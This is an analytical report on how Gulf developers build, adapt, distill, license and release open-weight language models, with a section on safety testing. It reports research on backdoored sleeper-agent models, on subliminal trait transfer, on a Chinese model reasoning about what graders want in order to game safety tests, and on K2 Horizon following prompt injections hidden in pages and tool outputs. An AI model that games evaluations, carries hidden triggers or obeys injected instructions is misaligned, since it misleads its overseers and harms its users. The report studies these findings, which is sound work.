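A developer can skip the main training run by downloading a strong open-weight model. It then trains the model further on local text, fine-tunes it on example answers, and perhaps adds reinforcement learning. The number of government-backed projects that do this more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, according to Center for a New American Security figures reported in Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026).

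Training an existing model further takes little compute. Humain built its Arabic model, Humain-M3, on the Chinese MiniMax M3 within three months, using more than 1 trillion Arabic tokens. About 23 billion parameters are active per token, so this training required roughly 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which 35,000 GB300s could in theory perform in about 75 minutes.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models a developer could download had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch's previous estimate was three months and about 7 points.

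Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven months for a visual test on furniture assembly. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests show.

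The estimated lag also depends on the index used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 3.4 months older on Artificial Analysis' index. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 was seven months behind.

A lag of four to seven months is still shorter than the Gulf's own models have managed. K2 Horizon was at least nine and a half months behind, so in September 2026 MBZUAI could have had a more capable model by downloading a Chinese one. The best Chinese open models are good enough for a lot of paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

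If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, a Gulf developer that had only adapted those weights would have to learn pre-training while frontier developers kept improving their models. A company that needs the US government's goodwill to import chips may also not want to publicize that its model is built on a Chinese one.

### The case of K2 Think

MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think in September 2025 as proof that a small model could compete with much larger ones. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it had changed the approach from "bigger is better" to "smarter is better", according to MBZUAI. The model has 32 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues describe how they built it:

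1. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with no special training in reasoning, so that the effect of their own work would show.
2. They fine-tuned it on public data containing worked solutions by another model, AM-Thinking-v1. It then solved about 79% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.
3. They applied reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a program can check. The score rose to 86%.
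4. They added help at the moment of answering. One model writes a plan, K2 Think produces three answers, and another model picks the best. This brought the score to 91%.

Their headline result was that K2 Think had a higher average score across four sets of competition problems than all the open-weight models in the comparison. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this claim within days. They found that about half the questions in the largest set, Omni-MATH-HARD, were also in K2 Think's training data. They also objected that MBZUAI had compared a system of several models with single models, had run some of those single models below their best settings, and had used an average that favoured K2 Think.

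The K2 Think paper reports enough numbers to check some of this. Its headline average pools all 263 questions, 173 of them from Omni-MATH-HARD, where K2 Think does particularly well against open rivals. The table adds a simple average of the four scores, which weights each set equally, and a row for K2 Think without its helpers.

| Model | Pooled average | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 80.2% | 88.1% |
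| K2 Think, full system | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2% | 78.5% |
| Nemotron 32B | 65.8% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4% | 77.8% |
| K2 Think, no helpers | 63.6% | 71.8% |

When each test is weighted equally, K2 Think falls behind both GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. Without its helpers, it also trails Nemotron 32B, a model of the same size that Nvidia built from the same Qwen family. The paper also makes a mistake about results on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Its text gives OpenAI's small GPT-OSS 20B a score of 42.2%, well below K2 Think's 64.0%, but its table gives GPT-OSS 20B 73.2%.

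K2 Think's base model, Qwen2.5, is another reason to doubt its results. Much of Qwen2.5's apparent skill on some older mathematics tests comes from having seen the questions in training, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data*. But memorization can't fully explain K2 Think's scores, because it scored 81% on AIME 2025, a competition held months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. K2 Think was probably a good small model with an inflated ranking.

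MBZUAI doesn't seem to have published a direct reply, but its next version addressed much of the criticism. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model built on the university's own K2-V2. The team removed questions that appear in the main tests from the training data and had Artificial Analysis evaluate the model. IFM reports the new model's scores as the success rate of single attempts, averaged over 16 runs. MBZUAI also narrowed its claim, calling K2 Think the strongest "fully open-source" reasoning model, a category that excludes most of the strong Chinese models.

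The extra training added four points to K2-V2's score on Artificial Analysis' index. On a factual test, it also reduced how often the model made up an answer when it didn't know the correct one, from 89% to 52%, but at that rate the model still needs supervision.

The episode suggests that foreign weights are useful for practice. Cheng and colleagues wanted to learn how to extend MBZUAI's own models, and they practised on K2 Think before those models were ready. Four months later they applied the same basic recipe to a base model that their colleagues had trained from scratch.

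### Distillation from stronger models

In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a stronger model, discards the wrong or badly written answers, and trains its own model on the rest. This is how K2 Think learned to reason in step 2. MBZUAI also distilled the smallest K2 Horizon model from several specialised teacher models. It answers 41.7% of AIME 2025 questions correctly, compared with 34.2% for a Qwen model more than twice its size, according to *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF*.

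Distillation needs few researchers and little compute, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the best models to learn from, forbid customers to train competitors on their models' answers. They also hide most of the step-by-step reasoning that would be most useful to copy. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models despite the ban. A Gulf company caught distilling an American model would be in a worse position than DeepSeek, because it might lose its chips. Learning from open-weight models would be safer, but they are already some months behind the best closed models.

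Distillation may also make later progress harder. In a side experiment, Cheng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the Qwen base model and improved its AIME 2024 result by nearly 40%. The same training improved the distilled model by only 5%, and the gains soon levelled off. They suspect that a model trained on another model's solutions becomes less likely to try other approaches. The distilled model still finished ahead, so distillation makes sense for a developer trying to catch up, but one that wants to surpass the model it distilled from may need to train without distillation.

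### Buying in a laboratory

Gulf investors can also put money into an existing laboratory, pay one to build a model for them, or host its computers. MGX and Humain own minority stakes in leading American developers, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI, as Martin reports. Such a stake can be very profitable, but it doesn't normally entitle the owner to the developer's model weights or its researchers' time.

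A host mostly learns to run data centres, which helps in a large training run but not in deciding what to train. Commissioned work teaches more of what a developer needs to know. Cerebras helped to train Jais, and Humain has hired the American company Reflection AI partly to teach its staff. How much the staff learn depends on how much of the work they do themselves.

A Gulf company could get the researchers it lacks by buying a whole laboratory. The US government can block foreign takeovers on national-security grounds, and would surely block the purchase of a leading American developer. Buying a smaller European laboratory might be possible. But if its researchers stayed in Europe, the Gulf company would own a foreign developer, and if it told them to move to the Gulf, the best could resign.

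Renting access to a finished model avoids the need to develop one, but the supplier's government can interrupt that access. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 within days of its June 2026 release because of an American export-control order, and full global service returned only in July, according to Wallstreetcn.

### What happened to other late starters?

xAI is the most encouraging precedent for the Gulf. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 scored above OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index, though by less than the margin of error. It led for four weeks, until GPT-5 overtook it. Grok 4 used more than a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored similarly, so a developer can to some extent use more chips to make up for less efficient methods. However, xAI's founders had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, so the company never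 had to learn how to build models from published papers.

DeepSeek shows that a few hundred people can be enough. Its reasoning model, R1, came out four months after OpenAI's first, o1-preview, though *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it did not fully catch up. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals and used them more efficiently, so its success supports recruiting excellent engineers more than it supports building a gigawatt campus.

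Chips alone are not enough. Meta had one of the largest fleets of AI chips in the world, years of experience and plenty of money, and still fell behind. According to the same analysis, Meta took more than a year to match GPT-4 with Llama 3 405B. Llama 4 then disappointed in April 2025, and Meta never released the largest version.

Meta responded by spending heavily on recruitment. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its AI work. Meta also reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scores 155.1 on Epoch's index. OpenAI and Anthropic had passed that level only two months earlier, though the margin of error is wide.

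Abu Dhabi and Riyadh could afford to do the same, but they would have difficulty attracting researchers who can already work at the frontier without relocating. Researchers could join MBZUAI's California lab without moving, but they would still be choosing a developer that is behind over one that is ahead. Large amounts of computing power might persuade some, since researchers at leading companies have to compete with colleagues for chips. A firm promise of 35,000 GB300s for one team would be unusual, and neither G42 nor Humain is known to have made one.

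### What does a follower inherit?

A developer that builds on another company's model can't count on inheriting its safety training. A base model such as Qwen2.5-32B has had little, because developers usually add safety training late in a model's development. This left gaps in K2 Think, which was built on that model. In its developers' own tests, K2 Think responded safely to at least 97% of the prompts in several collections of toxic or harmful requests, but to only 56% in the harder HarmBench and 47% when users asked for help with cyberattacks. MBZUAI says that K2 Think V2 refuses 89.5% of requests to write attack code, but it still rates the risk as critical in an area covering privacy and physical safety, where 83% of answers were safe.

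Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data are harmless. So a team that starts with a well-behaved chatbot and trains it on a trillion tokens of Arabic has to test it again, in Arabic as well as English.

A developer that builds on another company's weights can inherit the model's flaws too. The US government's CAISI looked for political censorship when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, and a developer that adapts a Chinese model for Arab users would want to do the same. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes how K3 reasoned about what a grader would want to see while doing biosecurity tasks, even when the prompt mentioned no grader. LatchBio did not study models built on K3, but if those models behaved the same way, their safety test results would look better than they should.

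Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has reported such a trigger in the models that Gulf developers have used, but a small team would have little chance of finding one.

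Training from scratch avoids hidden triggers in borrowed weights, but a model can still pick up traits from text that another model generated. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a teacher model with a particular preference could pass it to a student model through lists of unrelated numbers, though generally only when both shared the same base model. K2 Think met that condition because it and its teacher, AM-Thinking-v1, both started from Qwen2.5-32B. K2 Horizon has its own base, so the roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens in its training data are less likely to have had this effect.

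## What is Saudi Arabia's Humain trying to become?

Humain mainly wants to host other developers' models and sell access to them. It also invests in AI companies and offers Arabic models under its own name. Its clearest plan for a frontier model is a joint project with the French developer Mistral, but the companies have given no date or size for it. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Martin in September 2026 that he didn't think anybody in the Middle East could yet claim to have built a state-of-the-art frontier model.

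### What would "third-largest" mean?

Amin wants Saudi Arabia to become the third-largest provider of AI infrastructure, behind the United States and China, according to Dawn's *Saudi Arabia stakes $1tr on AI ambitions* (2025). Kahn puts the target at 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034. Both goals are about data centres and chips, so Humain could reach them without training any models.

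Humain's planned 6 GW would be 6% of the world's AI data centre capacity if the total were about 100 GW by then, and a smaller share if other countries built more. Saudi Arabia would also have to overtake the UAE, which plans 5 GW for its Abu Dhabi campus alone.

Humain pitches itself as a place to run finished models. Kahn reports that Saudi Arabia expects to do this for 30% less than in the United States, thanks to cheap energy and easy permits. Some of Humain's chip deals fit that plan. It has agreed to use Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 chips, which Qualcomm designed to run models rather than train them, for 200 MW of capacity. A $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 MW would allow either use, because AMD's chips can both train and run models.

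The shareholders describe the company in similar terms. When Aramco bought its 49% stake, Aramco and the Public Investment Fund said the deal would help Humain meet growing demand for "AI compute", according to Gulf News' *Oil giant Aramco takes 49 per cent stake in Saudi AI company*. They also promised to contribute talent, but did not say how many people or whether any of them train models.

### ALLaM

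The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, developed the first ALLaM models before Humain existed. It trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch, first on 4 trillion tokens of English and then on 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English, according to Humain's *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview*. That training took about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the compute TII used for Falcon 180B.

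ALLaM was good at Arabic for its size. In SDAIA's own tests, it averaged 64.4% across 12 Arabic scores, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B (60.6%) and every version of Jais tested, including one ten times as large. It did best on multiple-choice questions from the Saudi school curriculum, where it beat even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. But the larger Qwen models averaged much higher in Arabic, and ALLaM trailed the Qwen model of its own size by eight points in English.

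It is less clear who built the 34-billion-parameter version behind Humain's chatbot, Humain Chat. Humain (2025) says the model builds on SDAIA's earlier ones, but also that its own team built it "from the ground up". An outside evaluation, *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, credits SDAIA with the model and says Humain adopted it. Humain says its team has more than 120 AI specialists, 35 of them with doctorates, but that count includes the people who worked on the chatbot, so far fewer of them may be able to train a model.

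Amin's figure of about 4,000 chips for ALLaM doesn't show how large the training run was, because he didn't say which chips they were or how long they ran. If they were H100s running at the 42% utilisation SDAIA reports, they could have trained the 7-billion-parameter model in a day and a half. Still, TII used about the same number of chips for Falcon 180B, so the Saudi engineers have probably faced some of the same problems in keeping a large cluster running.

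Humain says the Canadian developer Cohere independently verified ALLaM 34B as the most advanced Arabic model "built in the Arab world". That category excludes American and Chinese models, which are the strongest competition. Cohere has since partnered with Humain, so a new verification from Cohere would carry less weight.

Humain also has a political reason to keep ALLaM. Kahn reports that its designers meant the model to avoid culturally and politically sensitive topics. A government that wants to control what a chatbot says about religion or the royal family may prefer its own model to a more capable foreign one.

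### humain-m3

Humain's newest model, humain-m3, is much larger, but Humain commissioned it from MiniMax, a Chinese developer based in Shanghai. Humain announced the model on 3 September 2026. According to Humain (2026), it has 428 billion parameters and is MiniMax M3 with additional training on over a trillion Arabic tokens.

The wording suggests that MiniMax also did the additional training. If so, Humain's staff may have learned less from humain-m3 than SDAIA's did from building a small model themselves. In Liu (2026), *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, the Chinese analyst Chen Jing says the Chinese side provides the core technology and initial weights, while the Saudi side gets infrastructure it can control and adapt. Abu Dhabi, by contrast, based the language models in Jais 3, its latest family of Arabic models, on MBZUAI's own K2 Horizon, according to Gulf News' *UAE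 launches Jais 3, Arabic-native AI for speech, writing and agents*.

Humain reports that humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic benchmarks and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Dou, in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3*, relates. Its announcement does not say who ran the tests. There are other reasons for caution:

- At an average near 90%, strong models may differ by only a few points, and small changes in how the questions are put can affect the ranking.
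- The questions are public, so some of them may have been among the trillion tokens of Arabic text.
- OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on the same day, so Humain was probably comparing its model with OpenAI's previous flagship.

An outside laboratory could settle some of this by testing all the models the same way. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) does this on a range of Arabic benchmarks, with up to 1,000 random questions from each subset and no worked examples. Its results came out in December 2025, before humain-m3 existed. The best open-weight model at the time was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, so Humain had good technical reasons to look to China for a base model.

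Humain offered the model to outside users before its safety training was complete. The September version is a "research and evaluation preview" for researchers, developers and companies. Humain said it would release the weights once safety training and alignment were finished, and was aiming for October. By mid-November there was no clear sign that it had, though it may have done so with little publicity. The announcement includes no safety test results and no list of the dangers Humain or MiniMax would test for.

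There is some outside evidence on ALLaM 34B. The evaluation of Humain Chat included prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers and rated the model's safety highly. But it covered only 115 answers across all subjects, and other language models did the grading. Its findings also can't be applied to humain-m3, which has a different base model and training.

### What do the partners provide?

Humain has signed agreements with many AI developers, but most of these agreements give it models to host rather than the ability to make its own.

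| Partner | What Humain provides | What Humain gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | $3 billion and a 500 MW data centre | Shares, and Grok for Saudi customers | Investment made, data centre agreed |
| MiniMax | A commission, at an undisclosed price | humain-m3 | Preview available |
| Reflection AI | Hosting, and possibly computing power for training | Reflection's first model, and help with ALLaM | Model due in late 2026 |
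| Mistral | Possibly data-centre capacity | Joint work on cybersecurity, voice and Arabic models | Announced |
| Cohere | 50 MW of computing capacity | Arabic models | Planned for late 2027 |
| Microsoft | – | – | Terms unclear |

Humain's investment in **xAI** has probably been its most profitable. Humain invested before xAI became part of SpaceX, which later went public, so Humain now owns SpaceX shares. Under a separate agreement, Humain has offered Grok to Saudi government bodies and companies since November 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN building national AI orchestration platform*.

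Amin told Martin that Reflection AI, an American company that develops open models, was teaching his team how to improve ALLaM until it became a frontier model. The plans announced a week earlier were more modest. According to Humain (2026), the companies plan to host Reflection's first model in Saudi Arabia after its release and will "explore" customising models together. Reflection may also train future models on Humain's chips, which would give Humain's engineers a chance to watch a large training run. But Reflection had not yet released a model, so its ability to teach Humain's team was unproven.

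**Mistral** comes closest to offering what Humain lacks. Mistral (2026) says the companies plan to develop "frontier models that perform strongly in Arabic language", as part of a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros. It does not say who will pay, who will own the weights or where the training will take place. Humain's researchers could learn a great deal if they helped train a large model from the beginning, but if Mistral does the work in Paris and delivers the weights, the project will look more like humain-m3.

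Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business AWS and others as Humain's partners, but doesn't explain what Microsoft provides.

### Does Humain need its own frontier model?

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that an American export-control order can cut foreign customers off from a model. A ministry or oil company that depended on the model would have had to replace it immediately.

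Martin, without naming Fable 5, asked Amin what such interruptions meant for Humain. Amin replied that building frontier models was "not trivial", though he expected the region to catch up eventually. He said that in the short term, open-weight models were his strategy "to guarantee sovereignty", whatever happened between governments.

His reasoning applies well to a repeat of the Fable 5 suspension. Once Humain has a copy of an open-weight model on its own machines, neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch it off remotely. Grok offers no such protection unless xAI gives Humain the weights, and Humain has not said that it does. The suspension is therefore a good argument for hosting open models, but a much weaker one for spending billions on a new model. It may have prompted Humain to move faster, since the company announced its deals with Mistral, Reflection and MiniMax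 within two weeks of each other that August and September. But Humain was already offering ALLaM in 2025, so the suspension can't have been its original motive.

Open weights also come with legal conditions. Humain said it would release humain-m3 under MiniMax's community licence. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, that licence requires commercial users of MiniMax M3 to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and, if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million, to get written permission from MiniMax first. Humain presumably got permission when it commissioned the model. But if the same terms apply to humain-m3, a large Saudi bank would need permission from MiniMax, a Shanghai company, to run the weights itself. If the bank ran them without permission, MiniMax could sue it but could not switch off its copy.

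Humain also depends heavily on the United States for hardware. Its most important chips are American, and it needs a US licence for more of them. Amin nevertheless called the company "completely independent, resilient and sovereign" in November 2026, according to Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*. He said that Saudis had built the software and would operate the infrastructure.

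### Does a Chinese base model put the chip licences at risk?

Humain can probably run a Chinese model on American chips without breaking any published rule, because downloading weights from China and running them for Saudi customers gives China neither chips nor computing power.

Humain has not said whether MiniMax trained humain-m3 on Humain's chips. If MiniMax used its own computers, Humain's licences were not involved, but if it used American chips in Saudi Arabia, a Chinese company was using computing power that the US government wants to keep from Chinese developers. Under BIS's November 2026 rule, anyone knowingly supplying chips for such work needs a licence if the supply exceeds about 760 H100s.

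Even that rule would leave room for a similar project. The additional Arabic training took roughly 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s would need:

(1.4 × 10^23) ÷ (760 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 526,000 seconds, or about 6 days

MiniMax could therefore adapt another model in Saudi Arabia in about a week without exceeding the chip threshold. The unpublished conditions on Humain's 2025 approval may be stricter.

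The bigger danger for Humain is political. Kahn reports that some American security experts were already worried about Saudi Arabia's defence technology agreements with China and Aramco's enthusiasm for Chinese models. Aramco now owns almost half of Humain. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the MiniMax deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while seeking large American partnerships. The Commerce Department could respond by delaying Humain's next licence or adding conditions, without accusing Humain of breaking a rule.

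Some evidence suggests that Washington will tolerate this. Aramco's digital subsidiary had been running DeepSeek's model in its data centres since February 2025, and the Commerce Department still approved Humain's chips that November. But hosting a model that anyone can download is a weaker tie than paying a Chinese company to build one, and G42 gave up Chinese hardware and investments before it received its chips.

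Humain could also change its base model fairly easily. If it owns the Arabic training text, it could train an open model from Reflection or Mistral on the same text, which would take 4,000 H100s little more than a day. The new model would need its own safety training and tests, and it might be less capable. But if Washington made Humain choose between MiniMax and its next shipment of chips, Humain would lose far less by giving up MiniMax.

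### Developer, host or investor?

Humain's spending makes it look partly like an investment company. It invested $3 billion in xAI, more than the $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco is paying for its stake in Humain. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Stargate UAE, that $3 billion would have paid for about 80 MW of data centres with around 40,000 GB300s, slightly more chips than Humain's US approval allows. A company focused on training a frontier model might have preferred the chips, although in early 2026 it would have struggled to install them quickly. Humain also plans a large venture capital fund and offices in the United States, France and the UK.

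However, its investments also support its hosting business. xAI, for example, is both an investment and the customer for a 500 MW data centre. Amin wants to be "a Switzerland for open models", with a marketplace offering American, Chinese and European ones. He is also building software to send each request to a suitable model and keep costs down. According to Middle East AI News, he considers this software a more important advantage than additional computing capacity. If Humain earns money whichever model its customers choose, it has less reason to spend billions on training its own.

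Humain could host other developers' models and also train its own, as Amazon does. Income from its marketplace could later pay for a serious training run. Its financing makes this difficult for now. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) reports that Humain relies on customers' contracts to attract loans and outside investors. Humain can sign a tenant before a data centre opens, but it would have no guaranteed buyers for a frontier model still in training. It is also preparing for a possible stock-market listing, and new shareholders might not welcome such an expensive experiment.

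Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that Aramco's purchase could mean either that Saudi Arabia is bringing its energy, finance and technology institutions together behind a single AI industry, or that Humain is struggling to attract private money. In either case, Humain's state-backed owners could fund a training run for national prestige, though they have not announced one.

Humain in late 2026 is therefore best described as a "host and marketplace." It has models under its name, but it has not shown that its own staff can train a large one from scratch, and it plans to use most of its capacity for customers.

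Amin has promised that on 15 December Humain will offer its complete range of AI services, including "the world's largest open-weight model", with 3 trillion parameters. He did not say who developed it. It could be Reflection's first model, which is due at about the same time, but neither company has confirmed this. Hosting a model of that size would not be very difficult, because at one byte per parameter its weights would take up 3 terabytes and fit in the memory of about a dozen GB300s. But if Humain's own researchers trained it from scratch, that would be the best evidence so far that Humain could become a frontier developer.

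## Do Gulf developers publish their model weights, and what if a frontier model were released?

Gulf developers publish the weights of most of their language models, and MBZUAI publishes much of the training data and code as well. So far this has probably added little to the risk of misuse, because anyone can already download stronger Chinese models. But if a Gulf developer published the weights of a frontier model, that model could be four to seven months ahead of every other open-weight model, and the developer could not take it back.

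### What they have released

TII has published weights since the first Falcon models in 2023, but the licences have varied. When it launched Falcon 40B, it wanted a 10% royalty from companies that earned more than $1 million a year from the model. Within weeks it dropped the royalty and switched to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model for any purpose. Falcon 180B's licence was more restrictive, allowing companies to build products on the model but requiring TII's permission to sell access to the model itself as an online service. The next generation had a TII licence based on Apache 2.0 with an acceptable use policy, according to the *Falcon2-11B Technical Report*.

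| Model | Year | Published besides the weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 2023 | Part of the training text | Apache 2.0 |
| Jais 13B | 2023 | – | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | – | TII licence that restricts hosting |
| Falcon 2 11B | 2024 | – | TII licence with an acceptable use policy |
| ALLaM 7B | 2025 | – | Apache 2.0 |
| K2 Horizon | 2026 | Pre-training data, checkpoints, logs, code | Apache 2.0, with CC BY 4.0 for the web text |
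| Jais 3 | 2026 | Samples of training data, checkpoints, logs, code | – |

Of the Gulf developers, MBZUAI discloses the most about its models. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) contrasts MBZUAI's K2 Horizon with Chinese open-weight models, which people can download without learning much about how they were built. But for the later stages of K2 Horizon's training, MBZUAI has published the programs that produce the data instead of the data itself, so outsiders have to generate their own version. Jais 3, which MBZUAI built with Cerebras and the G42 company Inception42, comes with only samples of its training data, according to *Jais 3* (2026).

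Saudi Arabia has been less open. The weights of the small ALLaM model are public, but Humain seems never to have released those of the 34-billion-parameter version, which outside researchers tested through Humain's chatbot. The company has promised to publish humain-m3 once the model's safety training is finished.

### What do they gain from openness?

A developer that trails the leaders can still be the most open. Eric Xing, who founded MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, told Reuters that he wanted K2 Horizon to be "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like". According to The Express Tribune, he also wanted to show policymakers and regulators that a model can be both open and competitive.

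MBZUAI also links openness to national independence, calling K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign" and the first model in its line to be open from end to end (MBZUAI, 2026). But publishing a model doesn't make its developer independent. MBZUAI became more independent by replacing Alibaba's base model with its own K2-V2, which it could have done without publishing anything.

Publishing the training data helps users who want to adapt a model. When they train a finished model on new text, it tends to lose some of its old skills. They can limit the damage by mixing in some of the original training text (data replay), but only if the developer has said what that text was. *K2-V2* gives this as one of the reasons for publishing everything.

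Jais 3 is the first test of the idea on K2 Horizon. The Jais team trained each K2 Horizon model further on Arabic text and replayed a fixed share of the original data. Average scores in Arabic rose by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model's size. Of 38 scores on agentic tasks for the models up to 36 billion parameters, 21 rose, 9 stayed level and 8 fell. None of the largest model's seven agentic scores rose, and four fell. The team thinks this was partly because the largest model learned from examples by MiniMax M3, which was weaker than the K2 Horizon flagship on the Arabic file tasks.

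A ministry in, say, Kazakhstan could follow the same recipe. MBZUAI's engineers have already helped to build models for Hindi (Nanda) and Kazakh (Sherkala), according to MBZUAI. A government with enough money could even repeat the whole training run. At 35% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, the flagship's 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would cost:

(2.4 × 10^24) ÷ (10^15 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 1.9 million H100-hours, or about $3.8 million

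That leaves out staff, failed attempts and experiments, but most governments could afford it. Countries that build on K2 would become familiar with MBZUAI's tools, and some might then rent computers from G42 to run their models. There isn't much evidence yet that this is happening. Openness may also help with recruitment, because researchers can show future employers what they worked on, though neither TII nor MBZUAI seems to have published figures on this.

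### Which dangers did they test for?

Safety tests come in two main kinds. A refusal test checks whether a model declines harmful requests. A dangerous-capability test measures how much the model could help someone with, for example, making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company, assuming it helps as fully as it can. Dangerous-capability tests matter more for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals.

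No dangerous-capability test of a Falcon, Jais, K2 or ALLaM model seems to be public, but MBZUAI has published a large set of refusal tests. *K2-Horizon*, which came out in November 2026, two months after the weights, reports 88 sets of chat questions and 311 tasks for agents. The chat tests assume an attacker with only ordinary chat access, while someone who has downloaded the weights has far more control.

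In chat, the flagship did well on plainly harmful requests, averaging 97.6%, but scored 76% on a set of requests for help with cyberattacks. Its predecessor, K2-V2, was somewhat better at resisting attempts to trick it (96.7% against 91.8%) but also refused many more harmless questions. MBZUAI also wrote its own questions about the UAE, including harmful requests involving government bodies and members of the royal family. The flagship refused 99.5% of those.

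The results were much worse when K2 Horizon could use a browser, files and a command line. It gave usable help in 42% of the 254 malicious tasks, compared with 28% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, 35% for Kimi K3 and 41% for a small DeepSeek model. In 40 of the tasks, the user asked for something harmless and the malicious instructions were hidden in a web page, file or tool output. The model fully refused only one of those 40.

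MBZUAI's researchers call this "shallow safety", meaning the model reacts to words associated with attacks but often misses what an action would do. They deserve credit for publishing such an unflattering result. But even the agent tests don't show how dangerous the model could be, because a model that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. The researchers suspect this is why their smallest model seemed unusually safe on one set of browser tasks.

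OpenAI did more before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. They also compared it with existing open models and concluded that it added little to what people could already download. A Gulf developer could run the same kind of test but would need specialists in biology and cybersecurity.

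### Why can't a developer undo a release?

A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it, add filters or switch it off, but it has no such control over copies other people download after a release. For example, *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, posted on Hugging Face by abenzerps, is a compressed version of one K2 Horizon model. Users downloaded this version 2,099 times in a month. If MBZUAI deleted the original, the compressed version would stay online, and any copies on those users' computers would remain too.

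A developer that releases its weights also can't see who uses the model or how. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a Chinese state-backed group using Claude for cyber-espionage and had banned its accounts. If the same group ran K2 Horizon on its own machines, MBZUAI would see none of that activity. The Apache 2.0 license doesn't forbid harmful use. An acceptable use policy like Falcon's gives TII grounds to sue, but only if TII finds out who broke the rules and can reach them in court.

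The built-in safeguards don't last either. Further training can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and people who want to remove them can usually do so cheaply. MBZUAI also publishes checkpoints from every stage of training, including those from before most of the safety training. These are valuable to researchers who study how models acquire their abilities, but someone who wants a K2 model with weaker safeguards could start from them instead of removing the refusals from the finished model. This hardly matters at K2 Horizon's level of capability, but a frontier developer would have to consider it before publishing its checkpoints.

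The most promising defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. Their models, which had about 7 billion parameters, withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand. The filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated subjects. However, the models could still use the missing information if a prompt or search tool supplied it.

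Three hundred million tokens is not much, though. For K2 Horizon's flagship, training on that amount would take:

6 × (24 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 34 H100-hours at 35% utilisation, or less than a fifty-thousandth of the computing used to pre-train the flagship. Renting ten times as much would still cost under $1,000. Filtering therefore hinders attackers mainly by requiring them to find the right text and know how to use it. It is also hard to apply to hacking, because a model needs largely the same knowledge to find and repair a security flaw as to exploit one.

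### Does one more open model make a difference?

People who favour open weights often argue that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in 2024, calling this "marginal risk" and comparing open models with closed ones and existing tools such as search engines. The argument works well for K2 Horizon because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are stronger overall and just as easy to download. Someone who wanted help with advanced science would have little reason to choose K2 Horizon, which does poorly at it.

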